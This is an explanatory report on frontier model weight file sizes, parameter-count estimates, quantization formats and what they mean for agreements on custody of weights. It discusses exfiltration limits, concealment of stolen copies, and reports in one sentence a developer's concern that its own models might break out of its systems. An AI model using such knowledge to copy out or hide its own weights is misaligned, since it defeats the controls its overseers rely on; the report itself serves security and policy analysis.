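# The size, compression and concealability of frontier AI model weights

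## What model weights are and why their size matters to inspectors

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training produces these numbers, and developers store them in ordinary computer files. Anyone with a complete set of the files and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Any agreement to keep a powerful model among known parties is therefore largely an agreement about files. Files have few physical properties that an inspector can use, and the most useful is size. The files of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, take up terabytes.

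### From parameters to files

Frontier models are neural networks, which perform a very large number of simple arithmetic steps in successive layers. In a typical step, the network multiplies each incoming number by a stored number and adds up the results. The stored numbers are called parameters. A layer that takes in 1,000 numbers and outputs 1,000 has a million multipliers, one for each pairing of an input with an output. It often has another 1,000 parameters, called biases, which it adds at the end. Engineers sometimes use "weights" to mean only the multipliers, but in security work the word usually includes the biases. The American research organisation RAND uses it this way in its report on securing model weights (RAND, 2024), the early reference point for this subject.

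Training sets the values of a model's parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its output is w times x. If w is 0.5 and x is 2, the output is 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so a larger w would give a smaller error. The training program moves w a small step in that direction, say 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, which brings it to 0.9. The output is now 1.8 and the squared error 1.44. A language model begins its training in the same way, but it may have a trillion or more parameters to adjust. It trains on trillions of tokens of text, and the right answer is the next token. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, often part of a word; RAND's rule of thumb is four tokens to three words. Nobody chooses the final values or can work them out from the model's design, so the only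 ways to obtain them are to repeat the training or copy the files.

A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, or binary digits, and eight bits make a byte. Developers commonly train and release weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that spends one bit on the sign, eight on the scale of the number and seven on its digits. Seven bits give coarse digits: the 0.9 of the example becomes 0.8984375, the nearest value that BF16 can express. Neural networks tolerate errors of this kind well. The size of the files follows from a multiplication:

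size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters in BF16 occupies 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). Some software instead uses tebibytes (TiB), which are 2⁴⁰ bytes each, about 10% larger than a terabyte, so it would show the same files as 1.82 TiB. An inspector who compares a declared size with a number on a screen has to know which unit each one uses. Quantization can reduce the bits per parameter well below 16 by storing each weight at lower precision, which makes each weight slightly inaccurate.

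Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the total parameter count, which determines how much storage a copy takes up, is larger than the active count, which determines how much arithmetic each token requires. In these mixture-of-experts models, most layers contain parallel blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Suppose a model has 2 billion parameters that every token uses and eight experts of 1 billion each, of which the router picks two. Each token uses 4 billion parameters, but the files must hold all 10 billion, or 20 gigabytes (GB) in BF16, because the next token may need different experts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the same design on a far larger scale, and its router picks 16 out of 896 experts. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists it at 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active, less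 than 4%.

Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, under terms that Moonshot AI explains on its *Kimi K3* page, so it is possible to see what a model of this class looks like as files. A user's copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, consists of 118 files. Ninety-six of them hold the weights, most at about 17 GB each, and they account for almost all of the 1.56 TB total. The total is far below two bytes per parameter because Moonshot AI stores the weights largely in a 4-bit format. A 7 KB configuration file records the architecture (the number of layers, their widths and the number of experts). Other small files make up the tokenizer, which converts text into token numbers and back.

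The small files matter more than their size suggests. In a Hugging Face discussion of a proposed replacement for Kimi K3's tokenizer, a user ran 1,016 test strings through it and found that every token number matched, but the model's chat format stopped working because the new settings lacked a template. However, a person can rewrite a template, and RAND pointed out that an architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". A limit on the volume of outgoing data would stop neither, so size can protect only the weights, if it protects anything.

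### Why the files are worth guarding

Sella Nevo and colleagues drew on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government to make RAND's case for concentrating on weights. Their argument starts from the fact that weights cost far more to produce than to use. To produce a frontier model's weights, a developer needs computing power, training data and training techniques. Estimates at the time put training costs at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and knowledge of the architecture, some of which the thief might infer from the weights.

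Those prices are out of date, and spending has grown enormously since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the compute commitments of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at roughly $800 billion, though that figure covers the whole company and not any single model. The price per token also understates a thief's costs, because it assumes large machines shared among many users, and someone with one stolen copy must first find a machine that can hold it. Even so, producing the weights still costs far more than using them.

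Copying model weights takes only a storage device and some time. The copy is identical bit for bit and the original stays where it was, so an auditor can't detect the theft by looking for a shortfall, as they could with stolen uranium. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo explained that a developer's monitoring no longer applies once the model runs elsewhere, and that a little further training can remove the refusals the developer trained into it.

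Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights once it is out. RAND cited two irreversible leaks, of a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024, though it treated only one as a clear case of a leading model getting out. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that studied open-weight models in 2024, made the same point about deliberate releases. A website can take the files down, but people who have already downloaded them can share them by other means. Mistral had published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator who could be asked to remove it.

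RAND judged weights easier to secure than training data or architecture, partly because few people need to read the complete files and partly because their bulk makes unauthorised copying "easier to monitor or prevent". Anthropic has since made use of that bulk by limiting the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, as described in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025). An attacker who has broken in must then either send the files slowly, which gives someone more time to notice, or send them quickly and trigger an alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's computing clusters blocked all outbound traffic by default, and fewer staff and automated accounts had standing access to systems containing weights. The company also named a newer danger, which is that its own models might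 break out of its systems or attackers might use models against those systems.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming legitimate use. Anthropic's experience is evidence against the claim that no working AI company could operate under them, but it does not settle whether they would stop a capable attacker. In 2025 Anthropic called its controls preliminary and said it expected to reach, over time, rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

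RAND also defined five security levels that have become a common measure. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, level 4 most routine operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considered level 5 unattainable in 2024. In December 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Anthropic does not claim a higher level. According to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's report put sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel techniques outside the scope of its protections, and added that no frontier developer met the standard of protecting against them.

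Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that AI models "are now tools of global and national strategic consequence". Anthropic's risk report also gave a reason to expect more attempts at theft: stealing the weights becomes comparatively attractive as developers close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities. The best known of these other ways is distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training a second model to imitate them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six firms based in China had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. An agreement on the custody of weights would not cover distillation, because no weight file moves and the imitator ends up with different weights.

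### Three questions for an agreement on custody

Suppose that governments, or developers among themselves, agreed to keep certain weights only in named data centres. Inspectors would have to ask whether a copy could leave unnoticed, whether it could stay hidden for years, and whether someone could run it without being detected.

Large file sizes help inspectors most when weights are being taken out, at least over a network. Transfer time is file size divided by link speed, so larger files mean either a longer transfer or a more conspicuous one. Reducing the bits per parameter shortens the transfer in proportion. Size is much less of an obstacle to a person carrying a drive out of the building, which is why RAND's level 5 calls for routine inspection of devices and supervised access for everyone. The risk also grows with the number of people who have access. Nevo calculated that if 50 employees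 can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not leaking them, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The figures are illustrative, and the calculation treats the employees' decisions as independent, but it explains why some of RAND's experts wanted access cut to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

The safeguards that developers have described help an owner who wants to prevent theft. An inspector must also allow for an owner who breaks the agreement. That owner runs the network monitors, grants the access rights and may have moved a copy of the weights elsewhere before the agreement began. A bandwidth limit that the owner controls gives the inspector no independent assurance, and no bandwidth limit can detect such an earlier copy.

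Once a copy is in storage, the model's size does little to help an inspector find it. A stored file needs no power and does nothing that anyone could observe, and a larger model only takes up more or bigger drives. The inspector has to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasts. When Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the problem would fade as newer models overtook the hidden one, Nevo said it depends on what the holder wants. In a race for economic or strategic advantage, an old model loses value, although a stolen one might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. If the model can help someone do serious harm, it can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one.

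Size matters again when someone runs the model. To answer at a useful speed, a computer needs the weights in fast memory, and for a mixture-of-experts model that means all the experts, including those that a given token does not use. Fewer machines can hold larger weights, so the holder is more likely to need equipment that others sell, host or supply with power. NTIA, writing about models in wide circulation, observed in 2024 that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, and considered this relevant to how well legal measures such as takedown requests could work. But a holder who wants only occasional answers from a private machine needs far less equipment than a public service does, and even less if quantization has shrunk the weights.

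## How many bytes frontier weights occupy

A model's file size in bytes is its parameter count times its bits per parameter, divided by eight. For an open-weight model, anyone can check both numbers in the files. Developers of closed models usually publish neither, so outsiders estimate the parameter count from the model's price, its speed or how well it recalls facts. Published estimates for a single closed model have differed by a factor of more than six, and the choice of number format can change the file size by another factor of three to four.

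### Kimi K3, from the model card to the download

Kimi K3 is a useful case because its files are public and its abilities were close to the frontier when Moonshot AI released it in July 2026. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that it ranked third in an independent evaluator's tests, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI rounds its parameter count to 2.8 trillion, while the hosting company Featherless lists 2.78 trillion. In BF16, which uses 16 bits per parameter, the weights would occupy 2.78 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes = 5.56 TB.

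The actual download is only 1.56 TB. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported the same total in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day the weights came out. Running the formula backwards gives 1.56 × 8 ÷ 2.78, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The file sizes on Hugging Face are consistent with that total. The first weight file is 2.34 GB, and the ones after it repeat a pattern of three at about 17 GB and one at 16.6 GB. The model has 93 layers, and all but one contain experts, so the pattern fits one file per layer. On that reading, the layers total 1.557 TB, which leaves a few gigabytes for the vocabulary tables and the image-processing component.

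The total can also be predicted without looking at the files, from the dimensions in Moonshot AI's model card. Each expert consists of three grids of multipliers, each 3,584 by 3,072, with 33 million parameters in total. With 896 experts in a layer and 92 such layers, the experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters, or 98% of the model. Moonshot AI stores them in MXFP4, a 4-bit format that takes 4.25 bits per parameter because each block of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor. The experts therefore take up 1.45 TB. If the other 57 billion or so parameters are in a 16-bit format, they add 0.11 TB, bringing the total to 1.56 TB.

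The same dimensions roughly reproduce the number of parameters the model uses per token. Sixteen experts in each of 92 layers contain 49 billion parameters, and adding the 57 billion outside the experts gives 106 billion, close to the published 104 billion. Two independent totals now agree with the published architecture, so it is very probably right.

An inspector could use this kind of check, because a developer who declares a model's architecture and number format has in effect declared the size of its files. A false declaration would have to keep all three consistent. File size alone doesn't identify a model, however. Featherless lists its version of Kimi K3 in an 8-bit format, which would take 2.78 TB. Converting the downloaded files to BF16 would bring them to 5.56 TB without adding any information. All three sets of files would hold essentially the same model.

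### The largest open-weight models of late 2026

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, in early November. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) described it as the largest open model in the world by parameter count. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gave its size as 2.8 trillion parameters in total and about 104 billion per token, the same as Kimi K3. It attributed the new model's improvements to more training, which changes the values of the parameters but not their number.

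According to Sebastian Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026), Moonshot AI kept 69 of Kimi K3's attention layers, the components that relate tokens to one another, in Kimi K3.1 Pro and replaced the other 24 with a different type. Experts make up 98% of Kimi K3, so this change should hardly affect the size of the files. A download in the same format would again be close to 1.56 TB.

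Most of the other very large open models are also Chinese. TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) reported a survey in which the largest Chinese open model of each month in 2026 had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest American one had under 130 billion in most months. Moonshot AI wrote on its Kimi blog in July that its models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months.

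Most of the parameter counts in the table below come from Artificial Analysis, an evaluation company. The exceptions are Kimi K3, the largest Qwen3.8 model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which appears in OraCore's *The Best Open-Source LLMs in 2026* (2026). Xinhua reported that Alibaba previewed the Qwen model in July and promised to release its weights. The last two columns show the formula's result for each count at 16 bits per parameter and at 4.5, the figure for Kimi K3's files. Only the 1.56 TB for Kimi K3 is the size of an actual download.

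| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5.6 TB | 1.58 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 5.56 TB | 1.56 TB |
| Qwen3.8, largest version | 2.4 trillion | not stated | 4.8 TB | 1.35 TB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.2 TB | 0.90 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 2.2 TB | 0.62 TB |
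| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 2.0 TB | 0.56 TB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 1.5 TB | 0.42 TB |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | 1.2 TB | 0.33 TB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 1.1 TB | 0.31 TB |

Some of the uncertainty in these sizes comes from rounding. In *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) put the model at one trillion parameters, while Artificial Analysis lists 1.1 trillion, a difference of 0.2 TB at 16 bits. Stanciuc also reported that Mistral's own quantized version runs on four NVIDIA B200 chips. Together these hold about 0.75 TB, so the quantized files cannot take much more than six bits per parameter, and the table's estimate of 0.62 TB is plausible.

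File size is a poor guide to ability. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, the largest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 46, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 33 with half the parameters of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26. An agreement that applied only to files above a certain size would leave out some models more capable than some it covered.

The amount of arithmetic per token doesn't determine the file size either, partly because of mixture-of-experts designs and partly because some newer models use the same parameters more than once per token. GLM-5.4, which dates from late November and has about 750 billion parameters, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice for every token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. It therefore does 106 layers' worth of computation but stores only 78 layers. The formula counts each distinct parameter once, however often the model uses it.

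### The training state is many times larger

Training a model involves storing more data than running it requires. BF16 is too coarse to record the small adjustments that training makes to each parameter. Near 0.9, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 would be lost to rounding. Training programs therefore commonly keep a second copy of every parameter in a 32-bit format, which takes four bytes per parameter.

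They also record how the error has responded to each parameter. Adam, the best-known method for choosing the steps, keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the error's slope and one of the slope squared. Together they let the program take larger steps where the slope has been steady and smaller ones where it has been erratic. The averages take four bytes each, bringing the total to 12 bytes per parameter. The BF16 copy used for computation adds two bytes, and the current slopes add another two, for 16 in all. A saved state from which training can resume needs about 12 of these bytes, because the program can recompute the rest.

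For a model the size of Kimi K3, 12 to 16 bytes per parameter comes to 33 to 44 TB, or 21 to 29 times the size of the download. These figures are conventional, and some developers use less storage, for instance by keeping one running average instead of two or by storing the averages at lower precision.

The extra bulk does little to protect the model, because nobody needs the training state to run it. Someone who wants to train it further can start from the weights alone and let the averages build up again. The training state matters to an inspector mainly as background storage traffic. During a training run, a developer repeatedly saves tens of terabytes, and a compact copy of the finished weights is about a twentieth the size of one such save.

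### Estimating closed models from price and speed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models. One way to estimate them is from a model's speed and price, because a computer has to read the weights it uses from memory for every token it produces. If a group of chips can read 5 TB per second and a model reads 100 GB of weights per token, a single user can get at most about 50 tokens per second. A larger model is slower on the same chips or needs more chips to reach the same speed, and the developer has to recover the cost through its prices.

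Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI applied this reasoning in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024). OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o and delivered 100 to 150 tokens per second. The older GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and reached at most about 55 tokens per second, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil assumed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and modelled the cost of serving it and hypothetical smaller versions on NVIDIA H200 chips at $3 an hour. A model about an eighth the size of GPT-4 fitted GPT-4o's price and speed, which implied around 200 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost more than GPT-4o, at $15, and was slower, at about 60 tokens per second. Erdil guessed that it had 400 billion parameters.

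Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The profit margin and number format are unknown. The starting figure for GPT-4 also came from outside OpenAI, so any error in it carries over to the GPT-4o figure. At 16 bits per parameter, the estimates would put GPT-4o's weights at 0.4 TB and GPT-4's at 3.6 TB.

These numbers are now out of date. Erdil attributed the shrinkage largely to demand, which had made it worthwhile to train smaller models for longer so that they would be cheaper to run. Erdil did not expect the shrinkage to last, and forecast an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4 and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

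The method has also become less informative about storage. Price and speed depend mostly on the parameters a model uses per token, which in the largest models are now a small fraction of the total. According to Willison, most companies offering Kimi K3 in July 2026 charged $15 per million tokens of output. Anthropic had charged the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Erdil estimated to have one-seventh as many parameters. A larger model can even have a lower price. Artificial Analysis currently lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 552 billion parameters, at $0.18 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 at $0.47 on the same price scale. The DeepSeek model is twenty times larger on disk, but it uses only 16 billion parameters per token, while the Qwen model uses all 27 billion.

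### Estimating closed models from obscure facts

Another approach tries to measure the total directly by testing how many facts a model can reproduce. An obscure fact, such as the year a minor university opened, can't be worked out the way a sum can, so it has to be stored in the weights, where it takes up space. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) builds a test on this idea. The test grew out of a habit of asking each new model about a student hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o recognized the contest but invented the names of its challenges, and nine months later Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

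Li cites earlier research which found that language models store between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. In principle, the facts a model knows therefore imply a minimum size. Specifying a founding year from the last five centuries takes about 9 bits, so a model that knew 10 million such years would hold 90 million bits and need at least 22 million parameters. But that is a tiny model, and no one can ask enough questions to show that a model has a trillion parameters this way. Li instead asked a sample of questions and compared the scores of closed models with those of open models whose sizes are known.

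The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. Of these, 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and typically ask for the founding year of an institution. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, employer or co-author. An AI model wrote 401 of the easier questions, and the rest are manual or supplementary additions. Each question's tier depended on which of six "landmark" models of increasing size could answer it. For example, a question went into tier three if the third landmark could answer it and the second could not.

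Li then plotted the open models' scores against the logarithm of their parameter counts and fitted a straight line, which gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score. In the revised version of the paper, each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points to the score. Among the mixture-of-experts models, total parameters, which determine file size, account for 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for parameters used per token. Later critics of the paper thought this comparison exaggerated the gap, because most of the models use similar numbers of parameters per token. Recall at a given size has hardly changed between model generations, so a line fitted to older models still applies to newer ones.

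The first version of the paper used 89 open models and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that circulated widely. Two outside researchers then reran Li's code with corrections and got about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Most of the difference came from how the code handled negative scores. To discourage guessing, Li deducted a point for each wrong answer but nothing for a refusal, so a model that guesses a lot can score below zero on a hard tier. For example, a model that gets 10 questions right and 150 wrong out of 200 scores −0.7. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero.

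This mattered because small models guess wrongly much more often than large ones, so the correction to zero mostly raised the small models' scores. It lifted the lower end of the line and made it flatter, so a given difference in score corresponded to a larger difference in size. Ten percentage points meant a 4.8-fold difference in parameters with the correction and a 2.3-fold difference without it. GPT-5.5 scored higher than nearly all the open models, so its estimate fell a long way without the correction. The two researchers also removed 131 questions with ambiguous or wrong answers, many of them about a computer scientist who shared a name with another.

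The corrected line fitted the open models less well than the original, accounting for 82% of the variation in their scores instead of 92%. The researchers did not offer 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate of GPT-5.5's size. A smaller penalty for wrong answers fitted slightly better than either version, but the sizes it gave for the closed models seemed too low to the researchers. A good fit to models of known size therefore does not show which scoring rule is right for the closed models. Across ten combinations of scoring rule and comparison set, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion.

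Li accepted the criticism and dropped the penalty in the revised version, so the score is now simply the share of questions a model answers correctly. The revision uses 93 open models and 1,311 questions. Li now estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and that Claude Fable 5 has about 3.5 trillion, with an interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The estimates are still very sensitive to small differences in score. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered 80.5%, and that 2.1-point difference alone produces a gap of more than a trillion parameters between the two estimates.

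Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and estimating its size from the rest. Of these estimates, 72% were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% were within a factor of three. The misses include a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that was estimated at 490 billion and a 109-billion-parameter Llama model that was estimated at 18 billion. The line is fitted to very few models above a trillion parameters, the largest being DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion, so the figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are extrapolations. Kimi K3, which has 2.78 trillion parameters, came out too late for the comparison set but would be a good test of whether the line continues straight.

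The method can also underestimate the size of models that often decline to answer, because the revised scoring gives a refusal the same mark as not knowing. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. The later models refuse far more often, so Li does not believe that they shrank and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

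Executives' public remarks occasionally provide a check on these estimates. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model of 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. Li's revised estimates are 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, with intervals from about 0.6 to more than 6 trillion. If Musk's figure is accurate, Li's estimates were about a third too low for both models, a respectable result for such a coarse method, but results for one company's models can't validate the method for other companies' models.

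### From parameter estimates to terabytes

Estimates of GPT-5.5's size in the debate range from 1.5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. The weights would occupy 0.84 TB at the low end if stored as compactly as Kimi K3's, and 20 TB, about 24 times as much, at the high end if stored in BF16. The table shows these two cases with Musk's figure for Grok 4 and Li's revised estimate for GPT-5.5.

| Parameters | Size at 4.5 bits | Size at 8 bits | Size at 16 bits |
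|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion | 0.84 TB | 1.5 TB | 3.0 TB |
| 3 trillion | 1.7 TB | 3.0 TB | 6.0 TB |
| 4.7 trillion | 2.6 TB | 4.7 TB | 9.4 TB |
| 10 trillion | 5.6 TB | 10 TB | 20 TB |

Neither end of the range is a firm limit. The replication's interval starts at 256 billion parameters, which would take up only 0.14 TB at 4.5 bits each, and the top of Li's revised interval would take up 30 TB at 16 bits. The middle of the range seems more likely than either extreme. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models with just under 3 trillion parameters, Musk gave figures of 3 and 6 trillion for Grok, and Li's central estimates for the strongest closed models are between 3 and 6 trillion. This evidence is loose, but it suggests that frontier models have a few trillion parameters, which would take up 1.5 to 3.5 TB in a compact format and 6 to 12 TB in BF16.

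Governments could remove much of the uncertainty by making developers declare parameter counts and formats, which the developers know exactly. An inspector could then check a declaration against the model's architecture, as can be done with Kimi K3's model card. A declared format would still be little guide to the size of a hidden copy, because whoever makes the copy can convert it to a smaller format first. It is therefore more prudent to plan around the left-hand column of the table, though a working copy can use even fewer than 4.5 bits per parameter.

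## How quantization shrinks the files

Quantization replaces each weight with a nearby value that takes fewer bits to store. Anyone who holds a model in BF16 can quantize it to less than a third of its file size and still have a working model. Nobody can undo the rounding exactly, because many different weights are stored as the same value, but further training can repair much of the damage.

### Rounding one block of weights

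To convert weights to MXFP4, the format of Kimi K3's experts, a program splits them into blocks of 32 and picks one scale for each block. It divides each weight by that scale and rounds the result to the nearest number on a fixed list. *QATFactory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers as 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. These 15 values use 15 of the 16 possible 4-bit codes, and the remaining code is a second zero. For each block, the program writes only the 32 codes and the scale to the new file.

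Suppose a block of 32 weights includes 0.021, −0.048, 0.006 and 0.090, and 0.090 is the largest. The scale should bring the largest weight close to 6, the largest value on the list, so it should be about 0.090 ÷ 6 = 0.015. MXFP4 allows only powers of two as scales, and the nearest is 2⁻⁶, or 0.015625.

| Original weight | Divided by 2⁻⁶ | Nearest on the list | Multiplied back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
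| 0.021 | 1.344 | 1.5 | 0.0234 | 12% |
| −0.048 | −3.072 | −3 | −0.0469 | 2% |
| 0.006 | 0.384 | 0.5 | 0.0078 | 30% |
| 0.090 | 5.760 | 6 | 0.0938 | 4% |

When the model runs, the computer multiplies each listed number by the scale and uses the result as the weight. The largest percentage errors fall on the smallest weights, which usually contribute least to the layer's output. The square root of the sum of the four squared errors is about 5% of the same quantity calculated for the four weights.

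One unusually large weight can increase rounding errors across a whole block, a problem that *QuantForge* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce. If one of the other 28 weights were 0.6, the scale would have to rise to 2⁻³, or 0.125. The weights 0.021 and 0.006 would then round to zero, −0.048 would become −0.0625 and 0.090 would become 0.0625. Smaller blocks limit the damage because fewer weights share the outlier's scale, but they require storing more scales.

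### Why "4-bit" formats take more than 4 bits

Common 4-bit formats take more than 4 bits per weight because they also store scales. An MXFP4 block has 32 4-bit codes and one 8-bit scale, for a total of 136 bits, or 4.25 per weight. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses the same list of values but has an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, so each block takes 72 bits, or 4.5 per weight. It also stores a 32-bit scale for each whole grid of weights, but this adds a negligible amount because a single grid in one of Kimi K3's experts has 11 million weights.

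Q4_K, a format from llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal machines, also uses 4.5 bits per weight but stores them differently. It divides each large block of 256 weights into eight groups of 32. Each group has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, and the offset lets the available values cover a range that is not centred on zero. Each large block also has two 16-bit numbers, one that sets the size of all its scales and one that sets the size of all its offsets.

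| Format | Weights per block | Bits for codes | Bits for scales and offsets | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 32 | 128 | 8 | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | 64 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Q4_K | 256 | 1,024 | 96 + 32 | 4.5 |

NVFP4's extra quarter of a bit improves accuracy. In *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4*, Chhugani and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured rounding errors on 1,000 sampled grids of numbers from two models with about 8 billion parameters each. Halving the block size cut the squared error by about a fifth, and the finer scale cut it by half or more. An NVFP4 scale can fall between powers of two, so the largest number in a block can land close to 6. MXFP4 scales must be powers of two, so that number may land on 5 and have to be rounded to 4 or 6, an error of 20%. The researchers nearly closed the accuracy gap in software, but partly by giving MXFP4 blocks of 16,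 which removes its storage advantage.

Developers also leave some parts of a model at higher precision, which raises the average number of bits per parameter again. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, gives enough detail to check this effect. The largest model, which its developers call 375B, has 379 billion parameters. They converted only its experts, which hold 97% of the parameters, to NVFP4 and kept the rest in BF16. The expected average is 0.97 × 4.5 + 0.03 × 16 = 4.85 bits per parameter. The weights shrank from 758 GB to 230 GB, or 4.84 bits per parameter. This is a 3.3-fold reduction, smaller than the fourfold reduction suggested by the format's name.

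### Quantizing a finished model

Rounding each weight to the nearest available value, as in the worked example, requires only the model's files. A program can read them in a single pass, and the arithmetic is simple enough for an ordinary processor. This is the crudest form of post-training quantization, which means quantizing a model after it has been trained. Better forms also use calibration data, a small set of sample inputs used to identify which weights matter most.

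GPTQ, a method from 2022, tries to preserve each layer's outputs and lets individual weights drift from their original values if that helps. If W is a grid of weights, Ŵ its rounded version and X the inputs that n calibration tokens bring to the layer, GPTQ looks for the Ŵ that makes

‖X(W − Ŵ)ᵀ‖² ÷ n

as small as possible. It rounds the weights a column at a time and adjusts the columns it has not yet reached to offset the error so far. Take 0.021 and 0.006 from the example, and suppose that their inputs are always equal, so only their sum, 0.027, affects the output. Ordinary rounding gives 0.0234 + 0.0078 = 0.0313, which is 0.0043 too high. GPTQ would round the first weight up by 0.0024 and subtract the same amount from the second, leaving 0.0036, which rounds to zero. The sum is now 0.0234, or 0.0036 too low.

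The gain is small for two weights but can be large for a row of thousands. If all their inputs moved together, separate rounding errors could add up, while GPTQ would adjust the remaining weights to offset each error, leaving only the error from the last weight. Real inputs are only partly correlated, so real gains are smaller. The method also depends on how well the calibration data represent the inputs the model later receives.

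AWQ, published in 2024, reduces the rounding error in weights that are multiplied by unusually large inputs. Suppose 0.006 is such a weight. The program multiplies it by 4 before rounding, and the model divides the matching input by 4, so the product would be the same without rounding. The enlarged weight, 0.024, rounds to 0.0234, which is equivalent to an original weight of 0.00586. The error falls from 0.0018 to 0.0001. This works because 0.024 is still well below the block's largest weight, so the scale does not change. Enlarging many weights at once would raise the scale and make rounding coarser for the rest of the block.

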